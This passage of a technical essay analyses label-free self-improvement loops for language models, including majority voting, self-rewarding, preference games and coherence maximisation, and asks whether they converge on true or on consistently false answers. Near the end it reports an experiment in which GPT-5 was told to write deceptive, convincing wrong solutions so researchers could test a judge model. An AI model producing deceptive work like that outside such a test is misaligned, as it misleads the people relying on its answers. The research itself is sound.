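$$C_{\text{cov}}=\mathbb{E}_{x}\left[\frac{1}{\pi_{\text{base}}(y^*(x)\mid x)}\right]$$

where $y^*(x)$ is the model's most probable answer to question $x$. If that answer has probability 0.60 on every question, the coefficient is 1.67. If it has probability 0.001, as the best version of a long proof might, the coefficient is 1,000. They prove that, for some classes of models, every method that only samples answers and evaluates their probabilities needs a number of samples roughly proportional to this coefficient. The first method matches that bound, apart from logarithmic factors and the required degree of sharpness. The penalised method also needs the top answer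 to be ahead of all others by some minimum ratio, but a version that deliberately explores unusual answers can succeed with poor coverage if the class of models has enough structure.

None of these quantities is calculated from the correct answer. To test whether the likeliest answer is also a good one, Huang and colleagues drew 50 answers per question and kept the most probable. Across seven models and six tasks, this often worked better than picking the likeliest word at each step. On MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems, the correct solutions from Phi-3.5-Mini, a small Microsoft model, had noticeably higher probabilities than the incorrect ones.

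Accuracy can rise without new information. For example, suppose a model gives the true answer 40% of the time and two different wrong answers 30% of the time each. With $\beta=1$ and the reference replaced each round, the probability of the true answer rises from 0.40 to 0.47, 0.61, 0.83 and 0.98 over four rounds. It rises because the errors are split between two answers, so the true answer starts as the most likely one. If all the errors fall on a single wrong answer instead, accuracy declines from 40% towards zero.

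### Two answers, worked through

Take a model that answers 55 with probability 0.60 and 54 with probability 0.40. It is convenient to follow the log-odds on the false answer, $L=\log(0.60/0.40)\approx0.41$, because the exact update simply adds the reward gap divided by $\beta$ to the reference's log-odds. If the reward is the current model's log-probability, the reward gap is $L$ itself. With the reference replaced each round,

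$$L_{t+1}=\left(1+\frac{1}{\beta}\right)L_t$$

At $\beta=1$ the log-odds double each round, and the probability of 55 rises from 0.60 to 0.69, 0.84, 0.96 and 0.998 over four rounds. Huang and colleagues' theory covers only a single round, but with a weak penalty one round can raise the probability nearly as much. At $\beta=0.1$ the exponent in their formula is 11, and the probability rises from 0.60 to 0.99.

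A majority vote gives a reward of 1 to the most frequent answer and 0 to the rest. With enough samples, 55 always wins the vote, so its log-odds rise by $1/\beta$ each round. This is slower than repeated doubling in the long run, but faster at first in this example.

Keeping the original model as the reference changes the result. With the log-probability reward the update is then $L_{t+1}=L_0+L_t/\beta$. For $\beta$ above 1 this settles at

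$$L_\infty=\frac{\beta}{\beta-1}\,L_0$$

which at $\beta=2$ is twice the starting log-odds, or a probability of 0.69. For $\beta$ of 1 or less the log-odds grow without limit. A majority vote with a fixed reference adds $1/\beta$ once and then stops, since later rounds solve the same problem again.

| Probability of the false answer | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
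| Log-probability, reference replaced, β = 1 | 0.60 | 0.69 | 0.84 | 0.96 | 0.998 | 1 |
| Majority vote, reference replaced, β = 1 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.92 | 0.97 | 0.99 | 1 |
| Log-probability, reference fixed, β = 2 | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.67 | 0.68 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Majority vote, reference fixed, β = 1 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |

The log-odds keep their sign in every row, so the favoured answer never changes. A fixed reference limits how confident the model becomes, but it can't change the favoured answer from 55 to 54. As with the majority map, swapping the labels would leave the numbers unchanged.

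With the log-probability reward and a moving reference, a round leaves the model unchanged only if $\pi^{1+1/\beta}$ is proportional to $\pi$, which requires every answer with nonzero probability to have the same probability. The fixed points are therefore the uniform distributions on any nonempty subset of the answers. Two answers give three fixed points (always 55, always 54, and a coin toss between them), and ten answers give 1,023.

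Only the fixed points that put all the probability on a single answer are stable. At a fixed point that spreads probability evenly over several answers, any small difference in log-probability between two of them grows by a factor of $1+1/\beta$ each round. Near a single-answer fixed point, disturbances shrink very fast. At $\beta=1$, a probability of 0.01 on one other answer falls to about 0.0001 in one round. An answer's basin of attraction is the set of starting states in which it is the most probable, as with the majority map.

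This calculation treats each answer as one text, but a real model can phrase an answer in many ways. Suppose it spreads the 0.60 probability of 55 evenly over three wordings, at 0.20 each, and always phrases 54 the same way. The most probable text is now the one that gives 54, the true answer. With the log-probability reward and $\beta=1$, the probability of 54 rises from 0.40 to 0.57, 0.84 and 0.99 over three rounds. So sharpening whole texts can change which answer is most probable even though the most probable text stays the same. It can equally well replace a true answer that the model phrases in many ways with a false stock phrase. A majority vote avoids this because it counts final answers, however they are worded.

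### A theorem about majority voting

He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, state the majority-vote result as a theorem about reinforcement learning without labels. In each round the model samples $N$ answers, the developer rewards those that match the most frequent one, and the model takes one training step. Let $p_k$ be the probability of the majority answer at round $k$. Their Theorem 1 makes two assumptions:

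- The majority answer is the same in every round.
- Its probability rises in every round, so $p_{k+1}>p_k$.

By the theorem, $p_k$ then converges geometrically to 1 at rate $e^{-1/\beta}$, so the remaining error $\varepsilon_k=1-p_k$ is multiplied by that factor each round. In the limit, the model always gives the majority answer, and different wordings of that answer keep their relative probabilities from the reference policy.

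Even if the majority answer never changes and its probability rises every round, that probability may not approach 1. For example, if the probability after $k$ rounds is $0.7-0.1/2^k$, it rises from 0.60 to 0.65, then to 0.675, but never reaches 0.7. Infinitely many increases can add up to a limited total, as they did in Nomakuchi's counterexample for EM.

He and colleagues' proof in fact uses a stronger assumption. It supposes that each step covers a fraction $\eta_k$ of the distance between the current probability and the exact optimum for that round, and that this fraction never falls below some positive minimum $\eta_{\min}$. Writing $\alpha=e^{1/\beta}$, the error then follows

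$$\varepsilon_{k+1}=\varepsilon_k\left(1-\eta_k\,\frac{(\alpha-1)(1-\varepsilon_k)}{\alpha-(\alpha-1)\,\varepsilon_k}\right)$$

The error converges to zero, but the stated rate holds only when every step reaches the optimum ($\eta_k=1$) and the error is already small. At $\beta=1$ that rate is 0.37. If each step covers a tenth of the distance to the optimum, the rate is eventually 0.94, and halving the error takes about eleven rounds instead of less than one.

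The proof also applies its final convergence rate to the early rounds, where convergence is slower. This is easy to fix because the error only falls, so a bound based on its starting value holds for every round. With $\varepsilon_0=0.4$, $\beta=1$ and steps that cover a tenth of the distance, the error shrinks by at least 5.1% per round at first and by about 6.3% later.

Whether real training keeps a minimum step is less clear. Many developers use GRPO (group relative policy optimization), which calculates each answer's advantage by comparing its score with those of the other samples for the same question and dividing by their standard deviation. *JURY-RL* (2026) points out that as the majority grows, the advantage of answers that agree with it goes to zero, while the penalty on dissenting answers grows very large. When 99% of samples agree, the advantages are about +0.1 for the majority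 and −9.9 for the dissenters.

Suppose the log-odds are the only parameter and each round has many samples. The expected step is then proportional to $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, while the exact update always adds $1/\beta$. Because the expected step shrinks to zero as $p$ approaches 1, no positive $\eta_{\min}$ exists. The probability still converges to 1, but the error falls roughly as $1/k^2$, which is slower than any geometric rate.

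He and colleagues checked their assumptions by training on each of four mathematics problems separately, with 1,024 samples per step. The majority answer never changed, and its share rose at each of the first ten steps. On one problem, the most frequent answer started with only 6.6% of the samples and had 99% by step 50. Between steps 20 and 50, the error on the four problems fell by an average of 8–12% per step, so convergence was roughly geometric over that range. If the runs used the default settings, which have no divergence penalty, the rate can't have been $e^{-1/\beta}$, because that formula would predict convergence in a single step.

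Two other results don't assume that the probability keeps rising. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves that gradient ascent on the majority reward drives the probability of the model's most likely answer to 1, whether or not that answer is true. *PowerFlow* (2026) proves that exact updates on the expected vote converge to the model's initial most likely answer for any sample size of two or more, as long as no other answer ties with it at the start and the initial model gives every answer some probability. The most probable answer is also the most likely to win a vote, so it gets the highest expected reward and remains the most probable. For example, if the answer 55 has probability 0.60 and the model draws three samples, 55 wins the vote 64.8% of the time and its log-odds rise by $0.296/\beta$.

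He and colleagues argue more broadly that all rewards based on a model's confidence sharpen its initial distribution. Their proof sketch for most of these rewards relies on a more probable text always getting a higher reward. This isn't true of some rewards they list, such as a text's log-probability divided by its length. A text of 10 tokens (words or parts of words) with a probability of 0.5 each is more probable than a text of 100 tokens with 0.9 each, but the longer text has the higher average log-probability per token. A loop with such a reward still makes the model more certain, but it may become certain of a different text from the one it initially gave the highest probability. In He and colleagues' training runs, rewards of this kind led to repetitive text.

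### Sampling noise and shared parameters

Exact updates never change the favourite, but real votes use a few samples. In a group of eight, an answer with probability 0.40 sometimes beats one with probability 0.60, and training then rewards it. Hwang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *The Race Is Decided Early!*, calculate how often the runner-up wins in the end. If each answer has its own parameter, this depends on the initial gap in log-odds between the two leading answers, measured against the square root of the training step:

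$$P(\text{runner-up wins})\approx P\big(\bar\sigma Y>\zeta_0/\sqrt{\eta}\big)$$

Here $\zeta_0$ is the gap, $\eta$ the step size, $Y$ a standard normal variable, and $\bar\sigma$ a constant that accumulates the noise of the votes. In one of the paper's examples, with ten possible answers, the top two nearly tied, and eight samples per step, the runner-up won in 30% of runs. Smaller steps or a larger initial gap make this less likely. Near a tie, the starting point therefore determines only the probability of ending in each basin.

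This noise gives a runner-up some chance of winning, and at the same gap that chance is equal whether the runner-up is true or false. The noise matters mainly at the beginning, because once one answer has built up a lead, the reward widens it. Hwang and colleagues count a question as decided when one answer reaches a probability of 95%. In the sets of questions that they kept training for 300 steps, none of the 1,792 decided questions changed its answer afterwards.

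Shared parameters cause a more systematic shift. A neural network uses the same parameters for every answer, so a training step that lowers the probability of the less likely answers also changes the probabilities of the two most likely ones, and it may lower one more than the other. The answer that starts slightly ahead can then lose even without sampling noise. Hwang and colleagues measured these interactions between answers before training and used them to predict which answer the model would settle on for each question. On multiple-choice questions with three models, the predictions beat a statistical model fitted to the outcomes.

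Questions also share the model's parameters, which is the most important limit of any calculation about one question. In *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026) found that at practical batch sizes, a question's own training signal accounts for less than 1% of the change in the model's answer to it, and the rest comes from the other questions in the batch. The majority answer was wrong on 76 questions in the first training batch of Qwen3-4B-Base, but Wilson et al. estimate that the combined update raised the probability of a correct answer on 82% of them. On held-out problems where the majority was initially wrong, training produced a correct majority about three times as often as resampling alone would.

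A majority-vote loop can correct a wrong answer that the model gives most often by learning from other questions. According to Wilson and colleagues, this works because the errors on different questions point in unrelated directions and cancel, while the correct signals share a direction and add up. When they randomly flipped up to 30% of the correct labels, the average direction of the update didn't change, but flipping the same share by a rule common to all questions made the direction wrong.

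They expect self-generated labels to fail where errors are shared, as with widely held misconceptions. The school rounding rule is such an error, since it gives the wrong answer to a hundred similar questions for the same reason. For such questions, the calculation with two answers may be a better guide than the results on mixed mathematics problems.

### Does iteration overcome a poor start?

The results so far suggest that the starting model matters a great deal, but *Why Self-Rewarding Works* claims nearly the opposite. It studies the loop in the first row of the table, with finite samples, and concludes that the influence of a poor initial model decays exponentially with the number of rounds. This would be good news for truthfulness if "poor" meant favouring false answers.

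The theory measures the quality of the model at round $t$ by its policy condition number,

$$\kappa_t=\mathbb{E}_{x}\left[\frac{1}{\pi_t(y_t^*(x)\mid x)}\right]$$

where $y_t^*(x)$ is the model's own most likely answer at that round. At the start this is Huang and colleagues' coverage coefficient. *Why Self-Rewarding Works* also calls $y_t^*$ the "optimal response", but nothing in the definition requires it to be correct. In the example with 55 at 0.60, $\kappa$ starts at 1.67 and falls to 1.44, 1.20, 1.04 and 1.002 as the model becomes certain of the false answer. By this measure the loop has succeeded.

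A first theorem shows that, on the hardest problems, one round of any method leaves the model without a majority answer on a share of questions at least of order $\sqrt{\kappa_0\log|\Pi|/n}$, where $n$ is the number of training pairs and $|\Pi|$ is the number of models in the class. A model that spreads its probability over many answers therefore can't become confident in one round with few samples.

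The main theorem is about $T$ rounds. Let $R_T$ be the share of questions on which the final model gives its own favourite a probability of at most $1-\delta$. With high probability, and up to logarithmic factors,

$$R_T\;\lesssim\;\frac{S+D_T}{\gamma\,\delta\,\sqrt n},\qquad S=1/\sqrt c,\qquad D_T=\sqrt{\kappa_0}\;\big(1+\sqrt{nc}\big)^{-(T-1)/2}$$

The margin $\gamma$ is the smallest gap in log-probability between the favourite and the runner-up, and $c$ is the lowest probability the favourite has on any question. The term $S$ doesn't depend on $T$. The term $D_T$ contains the initial condition number and shrinks exponentially as $T$ grows, which is the basis for the claim.

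The paper uses $\beta$ inconsistently, weighting the divergence penalty by $1/\beta$ in one equation and by $\beta$ in the loss and the proof. If $\beta$ is the weight of the penalty, as in the calculations above, the theorem requires it to be at most of order $1/\sqrt n$, which makes the penalty very weak. With 10,000 pairs and $\beta=0.01$, a single exact round raises each probability to the power 101 and renormalizes, so the probability of the answer 55 goes from 0.60 to almost 1. Later rounds mostly correct sampling error.

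A bigger problem is in the definition of $c$. The minimum runs over all rounds from 0 to $T$, so it includes the initial model. Every favourite therefore starts with a probability of at least $c$, and it follows that

$$\kappa_0\le\frac{1}{c}\qquad\text{and so}\qquad\sqrt{\kappa_0}\le\frac{1}{\sqrt c}$$

The decaying term in the bound is never larger than the constant term, so further rounds can at most halve the bound from its value after one round. Because $c$ depends on the initial model, a poor start continues to affect the bound. If the initial model's most likely answer to some question has a probability of only 0.01, then $1/\sqrt c$ is at least 10, however many rounds follow.

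The paper's formula for the number of rounds needed to remove the effect of initialisation has the same problem. It requires $T$ to be at least of order $\log(c\kappa_0)/\log(1+\sqrt{nc})$. But $c\kappa_0$ is at most 1, so its logarithm is zero or negative, and zero rounds would satisfy the requirement.

The proof describes the condition number as contracting towards a fixed value $U$, with

$$\kappa_T\le U+q^T(\kappa_0-U),\qquad q\approx\frac{1}{1+\sqrt{nc}}$$

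In the proof, $U$ is at least $1+1/c$, which is larger than $\kappa_0$, so the bound starts at $\kappa_0$ and gets worse with each round. It is also weaker than $\kappa_T\le1/c$, which follows from the definition of $c$ alone.

The exact calculation shows that a loop can still make an uncertain model confident. Suppose a model has 99 possible answers, one with probability 0.02 and the other 98 with 0.01 each. At $\beta=1$, the favourite's probability rises from 0.02 to 0.04, 0.14, 0.72 and 0.9985 over four iterations, and the condition number falls from 50 to about 1. If the model's slight initial preference was right, the loop also makes it more accurate.

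If the initial model prefers a wrong answer, the proof implies that training is less likely to correct it. The central step bounds the share of questions on which the new model gives too little probability to the previous model's favourite answer. Whenever the new model gives that answer more than half of its probability, that answer remains the favourite. So on every question where this happens in every round, the final favourite is the initial one. The paper suggests that iteration protects a flawed initial model from amplifying its biases, but when the initial favourite is false, the theorem describes training that amplifies the bias.

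### Preference games

In the loops above, the reward comes from the model's own probabilities. If a judge compares the answers instead, its verdict can disagree with those probabilities, and the answer that was most probable at the start need not win. *Self-Play Preference Optimization for Language Model Alignment* (Wu, Sun and colleagues, 2024) studies a loop of this kind. Its method, SPPO, treats training as a game between two copies of a model. Each copy gives an answer, and a preference oracle, which may be a human or a language model, picks the winner.

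Let $P(y\succ y'\mid x)$ be the probability that the oracle prefers $y$ to $y'$, and let $P(y\succ\pi_t\mid x)$ be its average over answers $y'$ from the current model. With $\beta$ again as the weight of the penalty, the ideal update is

$$\pi_{t+1}(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_t(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\big(P(y\succ\pi_t\mid x)/\beta\big)$$

An answer gains probability if it wins more often than the model's average answer. The goal is a Nash equilibrium, here a policy that no other policy beats more than half the time. This definition also works when preferences are cyclic (A beats B, B beats C and C beats A), which a single score per answer can't represent. By SPPO's theorem, if each update is exact and $\beta$ grows in proportion to $\sqrt T$, the average of the policies from $T$ rounds approaches an equilibrium, with a gap that shrinks as $1/\sqrt T$.

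The theorem concerns the average model over all rounds, and the final model can behave differently. Suppose the oracle always prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. The only equilibrium gives each answer a probability of one third. But with exact updates from any other starting point, the product of the three probabilities falls every round, so the current model moves away from the equilibrium while the average approaches it.

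With only two answers there is no circle, and the loop behaves like the earlier example with a fixed verdict. If the oracle prefers 55 to 54 with probability $s$, the log-odds on 55 change by $(s-\tfrac12)/\beta$ each round, regardless of the model's current probabilities. At $s=0.525$ and $\beta=0.1$, they rise by 0.25 per round, so a model that starts at 90% on the correct answer, 54, favours 55 after nine rounds. The starting point stops mattering, as hoped for in *Why Self-Rewarding Works*, but the oracle's preference then determines the answer. If the oracle slightly preferred 54, the loop would correct a model that started out wrong.

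In their experiments, Wu, Sun and colleagues used PairRM, a separate model with 0.4 billion parameters trained on human preferences, as the oracle. It stayed fixed while the language model changed, which makes it an external signal, though not necessarily a truthful one. The equilibrium reflects PairRM's rankings, including any consistent errors in them.

The theorem doesn't cover a model that acts as its own oracle, because its preferences then change each round. Suppose the model prefers each answer in proportion to its current probability, so that if it gives 55 a probability of 0.60, it picks 55 over 54 in 60% of comparisons. Each round then changes the log-odds of 55 by $(p-\tfrac12)/\beta$, where $p$ is the current probability of 55. The fixed points are again 0, ½ and 1, and a model that starts at 0.60 converges to always answering 55.

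## How a consistent set of false beliefs becomes stable

The calculations so far treated each question on its own, but a model's beliefs support one another. A model that believes Python always rounds a half up will answer that `round(54.5)` returns 55 and that `round(2.5)` returns 3, and any one of these beliefs makes the other two more plausible. A loop that rewards agreement could settle on these false beliefs for any of three reasons, each of which needs a different remedy. The true answers may score higher but the loop can't reach them (a local optimum), they may score the same (a tie), or they may score lower (the wrong objective).

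### Three linked statements

The correct answers are 54, 2, and "Python rounds a half to the nearest even number". Suppose a set of three answers scores 1 for each pair that agrees and $h$ for each correct answer. Here $h$ stands for whatever in the score distinguishes truth from falsehood, such as known answers or what the model learned in pretraining. If the training text repeats the misconception more often than the fact, $h$ is negative.

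| Correct answers | Agreeing pairs | Score, h = 0.2 | Score, h = 0 | Score, h = −0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1.2 | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| 2 | 1 | 1.4 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| 3 | 3 | 3.6 | 3.0 | 2.4 |

At $h=0.2$ the true state has the highest score, 3.6. The all-false state scores 3.0, but correcting one of its answers breaks two agreements and lowers the score to 1.2, and correcting two gives only 1.4. A loop that accepts only improvements therefore stays in the all-false state unless it can change all three answers at once.

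With no external signal ($h=0$), the two consistent states score equally, so the starting point or chance decides which one the loop reaches, and a better search wouldn't favor the true one. Even a slight external signal would make the true state score higher, but a loop already at the false state would still have to pass through lower-scoring states to reach it.

At $h=-0.2$ the all-false state is the global optimum and the all-correct state is only a local one. A loop that starts at the all-correct state and makes small changes stays there, but a thorough search would move to the all-false state. Better search can therefore do harm, and the only remedy is to change the score.

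The gap widens as more beliefs become linked. With $n$ statements that all support one another, correcting $k$ of them from the all-false state changes the score by

$$k\,\big(h-(n-k)\big)$$

so a single correction pays only if $h$ is larger than $n-1$. With ten statements and $h=2.5$, the loop would have to correct eight at once before the score rose. Real networks may find this easier than the formula suggests, because one training step on shared parameters could correct many answers together.

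An experimenter who knows the right answers can tell the cases apart by comparing the score of the correct set with the score of the set where the loop stopped. Most of the experiments below don't report this comparison, so we have to infer which case applies by seeing which remedy works.

### Pseudo-labels and reused data

The problem arose before language models, in pseudo-labelling, where a classifier labels new examples itself and then trains on those labels. *Statistical and Algorithmic Insights for Semi-supervised Learning with Self-training* (Oymak and Gulcu, 2020) analyses this using two Gaussian groups in 400 dimensions, starting from only 20 labelled examples. Twenty rounds of self-training on the same unlabelled examples improved on a single round but ended at a suboptimal fixed point. Three rounds with a fresh batch of unlabelled examples each time did noticeably better.

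Part of that advantage may come from having more data, since three fresh batches contain three times as many examples. But Oymak and Gulcu attribute it to confirmation bias, in which a classifier retrained on the same examples keeps the errors it made on them. A fresh batch changes the objective slightly, so a state that is fixed for one batch need not be fixed for the next. Such a state looks most like the local optimum, although Oymak and Gulcu don't compare scores on the reused data. For a language model, the result suggests that new questions would help more than extra rounds on old ones, though they would help less if they all led the model to make the same mistake.

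They also prove that if the two classes have no gap between them and the classifier minimises squared error, training on pseudo-labels leaves every label unchanged, even with unlimited data. If the classifier accepts all its own labels, the lowest achievable loss is $1-2/\pi$, about 0.36, for every starting classifier, so fresh samples can't distinguish good classifiers from bad ones.

Regularisation, here by stopping after one gradient step, breaks this tie. Each round then multiplies the cotangent of the angle between the classifier and the true direction by $1+1/\sigma^2$, where $\sigma$ is the noise level. At $\sigma=0.75$, an angle of 60° shrinks to about 32° and then 13°. The angle shrinks because the data vary most along the direction that separates the classes. Oymak and Gulcu also show a data set in which the classes differ along one axis but the widest gap lies along the other.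 The wrong grouping then has the lower loss, and no amount of unlabelled data will correct it.

### Removing contradictions

Reflective equilibrium, an idea from Nelson Goodman and John Rawls, is a philosophical precedent for the hope that coherence leads to truth. To reach it, a person revises principles and particular judgments until they no longer conflict. Betz and Richardson (2022) tried a version of this on small language models in *Judgment aggregation, discursive dilemma and reflective equilibrium*.

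The models were trained from scratch on texts by simulated authors, each of whom had a consistent ranking of up to 200 items. The items can be pictured as tennis players ordered by height. A model that absorbs the majority view on each sentence can be inconsistent even though every author is consistent. If three authors rank the players A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B from tallest to shortest, two of them hold that A is taller than B, two that B is taller than C, and two that C is taller than A.

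For 600 steps, each model then wrote texts that started from sentences it strongly believed, and trained on the texts it scored highest. One group of models had originally trained on texts by 15 authors who disagreed widely and could express only part of their beliefs. In this group, the share of triples that violated transitivity fell from roughly 15% to under 4%. More training on the original texts had no comparable effect. The models sometimes wrote a consequence of their beliefs that they gave a low probability, and training on it revised the belief. Over time, the revisions became smaller and the beliefs settled.

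Betz and Richardson point out that their set-up has no ground truth, so it can't show whether the new equilibrium is more accurate. Exchanging "taller" and "shorter" in every sentence would give an equally consistent set of beliefs, so logic alone leaves the two sets tied, which is the case $h=0$.

Deductive Closure Training applies a similar idea to real facts. Akyürek, Akyürek and colleagues (2024), in *Deductive Closure Training of Language Models for Coherence, Accuracy, and Updatability*, have the model write a set of claims and then, for each one, further statements that it implies or contradicts. The model estimates how likely each statement $r_j$ is to be true. The method then chooses the most probable assignment of truth values $t_j$ that respects the logical links,

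$$T^*=\arg\max_{T\ \text{consistent}}\ \prod_j p(t_j\mid r_j)$$

and trains the model on the result.

Suppose the model gives the even-number rule a probability of 0.60 and its consequence, that `round(54.5)` returns 54, a probability of 0.45. Accepting both gives a score of 0.27 and rejecting both gives 0.22, so the method accepts both and corrects the answer. But if the consequence has a probability of 0.39, accepting both gives 0.234 and rejecting both gives 0.244, so the method discards the true rule. Adding a second consequence at 0.39, that `round(2.5)` returns 2, widens the gap, with a score of 0.091 for accepting all three and 0.149 for rejecting them. The search is exact here, so the error comes from the objective and not from a local optimum.

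Akyürek and colleagues prove that a simplified version of the method helps if two conditions hold. The model's starting answers to related questions must be correct with probability at least $p^*$, and seeing a correct related answer must multiply the probability of answering the new question correctly by at least $1/p^*$ on average. Suppose the model answers the new question correctly 39% of the time. If $p^*$ is 0.8, a correct related answer has to raise that to 49%, which seems plausible. If the related questions are also about rounding and the model gets only 39% of them right, $p^*$ can be at most 0.39, so a correct related answer would have to raise the probability to 100%. The method could still help without meeting these conditions, but they fail where the model makes the same errors on the related questions as on the new one.

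In practice, the method raised Llama 2 7B's accuracy on CREAK, a set of true and false claims about people, places and things, from 71.7% to 83.5% without labels for the training claims. Much of the gain didn't depend on logic, since training only on the model's own judgments of its initial claims reached 80.0%.

A second test used 250 pairs of similar claims, one true and one false. The share of pairs in which the model called both claims true fell from 34.4% to 19.2%, and the share it got entirely right rose from 36.8% to 49.6%. Together with the reported accuracies, these figures imply that reversed pairs, where the model accepts the false claim and rejects the true one, fell from about 10% to 4%. A reversed pair is a small set of consistent false beliefs, so coherence training mostly moved this model toward the truth on these facts. But a variant that used only contradictions cut the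 both-true share further, to 12.0%, without being more accurate. The same arithmetic implies that this variant called both claims false in 37% of pairs, up from 18% before training.

Akyürek and colleagues warn that the method may perpetuate false beliefs in some domains without their tests detecting them, and that someone could use it to train a model on logically consistent falsehoods.

### Internal Coherence Maximization

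The strongest results for coherence come from Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM), which Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*. ICM labels a whole data set so that each label is easy to predict from the others, and a developer then trains the model on those labels. For a set $D$ of examples $x_i$ with labels $y_i$, the score is

$$U(D)=\alpha\sum_i\log P\big(y_i\mid x_i,\,D\setminus(x_i,y_i)\big)-I(D)$$

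The sum measures mutual predictability, which is how well the pretrained model predicts each label when the other labelled examples are in its prompt. $I(D)$ counts logical contradictions, such as two different answers to the same question both marked true, and $\alpha$ sets the balance between the two terms.

Finding the best set of labels is infeasible for more than a thousand examples, so ICM searches step by step. It starts with about eight random labels, picks another example, gives it the label to which the model assigns the highest probability, and repairs any contradictions. It keeps the change if the score rises. If the score falls by $\Delta$, it keeps the change with probability $e^{-\Delta/T}$, where the temperature $T$ decreases over time. In the three-statement example, the first correction lowers the score by 1.8 points. The search would accept it 17% of the time at $T=1$ but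 only 0.25% of the time at $T=0.3$.

The results were good enough that Wen and colleagues suspected a leak of the true labels, and one of them replicated the findings independently. Training on ICM's labels matched training on correct labels on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, and on checking solutions to school mathematics problems. It beat training on crowdsourced human labels on judging which of two replies was more helpful and harmless. Wen and colleagues also trained an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet, a 2025 Anthropic model, without human preference labels. On average, it matched a counterpart trained on production-grade labels, scoring higher on chat and safety and lower on mathematics and code.

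The most important result here is on TruthfulQA, where the search with Llama 3 70B found the truth rather than the common misconceptions. A good search should have found the misconceptions if they formed the model's most coherent set of answers, so this suggests that $h$ was positive for most of these questions. With the smaller 8B model, the search did somewhat worse than training on correct labels, so $h$ may depend on how much a model knows.

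Wen and colleagues also report two kinds of failure. When the search started with every example already labelled, either at random or by the model's first guess, it often got trapped. Starting with eight labels worked much better under the same score, so the trap was a local optimum. The other failure, giving every example the same label, comes from the objective itself, which rewards such labels because they are highly predictable. The contradiction term is meant to prevent this, but on TruthfulQA and the mathematics problems it only forbids marking two different answers to the same question as true, so it still allows every answer to be marked false.

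In a third test, the better of two poems was, by definition, the one that mentioned the sun. ICM did no better than guessing, because nothing in the pretrained model connects poem quality with the sun. This preference was arbitrary, but ICM would also do no better than guessing on a fact that the model never learned.

### The theory of coherence optimization

Why should labels that predict one another also be true? Qiu, Ismail and colleagues (2026) offer an explanation in *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization*. They define the coherence of a complete set of answers $a_1,\dots,a_m$ as

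$$\chi=\sum_{n=1}^{m}\log_2 P(a_n\mid a_1,\dots,a_{n-1})$$

which is the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to all the answers together. ICM differs in predicting each answer from all the others, not just the earlier ones.

The most coherent set of answers can differ from the most probable answer to each question taken separately. In one example, a model gives mayonnaise on a burger a probability of 0.30, always paired with mayonnaise on the fries. Mustard on a burger is more probable at 0.35, but that probability is split evenly between two choices for the fries, at 0.175 each. The most coherent pair is therefore mayonnaise on both, even though sharpening the burger question separately would never choose mayonnaise. Linking questions can therefore correct a wrong first answer.

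Qiu and colleagues find coherent sets of answers using Gibbs sampling, which repeatedly picks a question and resamples its answer given the current answers to all the others. They prove that, in the long run, the sampler visits each set of answers in proportion to $2^{\lambda\chi}$, where a larger $\lambda$ favours coherent sets more strongly. The proof assumes that the order of the questions doesn't matter and that the sampler can get from any set of answers to any other. Language models satisfy the first condition only approximately.

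In principle, this solves the problem of local optima. If we use the three-statement score at $h=0.2$ as the coherence and set $\lambda=5$, the sampler eventually spends 89% of its time at the all-correct state. Starting from the all-false state, it needs about 1,160 resamplings on average to get there. At $\lambda=10$ the share rises to 98%, but the average number of resamplings rises to about 490,000. At $h=-0.2$ and $\lambda=5$, the same theorem implies that the sampler eventually spends 89% of its time at the all-false state.

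The outcome then depends on the sign of $h$. Qiu and colleagues address this by arguing that coherence optimization will not settle on a "coherent-but-false" peak such as a conspiracy theory. The pretrained model already contains a great deal of knowledge, so most false peaks contradict it and score lower from the start. This argument is reasonable for isolated errors and fringe beliefs, but weaker for a misconception that the training text repeats more often than the fact. By saying "most", Qiu and colleagues allow for such exceptions. They also leave open whether this knowledge is enough to single out one equilibrium.

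A second theorem states that coherence is the best regulariser of its type for learning from a mixture of labelled and unlabelled questions, provided the prior is as close as possible to the process that generates the true answers. It assumes a permitted failure probability $\delta$ so small that $\log_2(1/\delta)$ far exceeds the number of bits needed to describe the answers under the prior, which Qiu and colleagues call a strong assumption. If the answers take 1,000 bits, $\log_2(1/\delta)$ might be 10,000. The guaranteed accuracy then includes a loss of $\sqrt{20{,}000/N}$, where $N$ is the number of labelled answers, so the guarantee is uninformative when $N$ is below about 20,000. The theorem therefore describes how coherence can extend an external signal, but doesn't show that it can replace one.

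The theory also differs from a self-preference loop in its starting point. In its version for training, each round starts again from the same base model. In iterative training, each round continues from the last, which according to the paper usually ends in model collapse. A loop that replaces its reference policy every round also replaces the prior that the argument depends on.

The experiments are preliminary. Llama 3.2 1B's accuracy on sets of 100 school mathematics problems rose from 24.9% to 35.6% over 40 rounds. When the sampler used only the current answers as context, it was unstable and occasionally collapsed, perhaps because it had found highly coherent but poor answers. Drawing half the samples from the original context reduced the problem, much as a fixed reference policy limits how far a self-improvement loop can move from that policy.

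In another experiment, GPT-5 wrote honest solutions to sets of related mathematics problems, and deliberately wrong but convincing ones. A very small judge model (0.6 billion parameters) assigned higher probability to the deceptive solutions when it scored them one at a time. The honest solutions scored higher when it measured how well the solutions in a set predicted one another, which is close to the direct test of the three cases. But GPT-5 had been instructed to write the errors, whereas a model with a systematic misconception would make errors that fit together. Qiu and colleagues say it is unclear whether naturally occurring falsehoods would show the same pattern.

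### When the most coherent answer is not the true one

A model's answers can become more coherent by sharing something other than truth. Qiu and colleagues ran 2,048 rounds of Gibbs sampling with Claude 3.5 Haiku, an older Anthropic model, on twelve scientific questions and four emotional ones. The scientific answers gradually took on the style of the emotional ones. Asked how photosynthesis works, the model ended up describing "a sacred invitation to explore the remarkable, infinite creativity of biochemical becoming". They describe the set-up as lightly cherry-picked, but the answers did become more alike by sharing a tone, and the score did not favor a shared set of facts over that.

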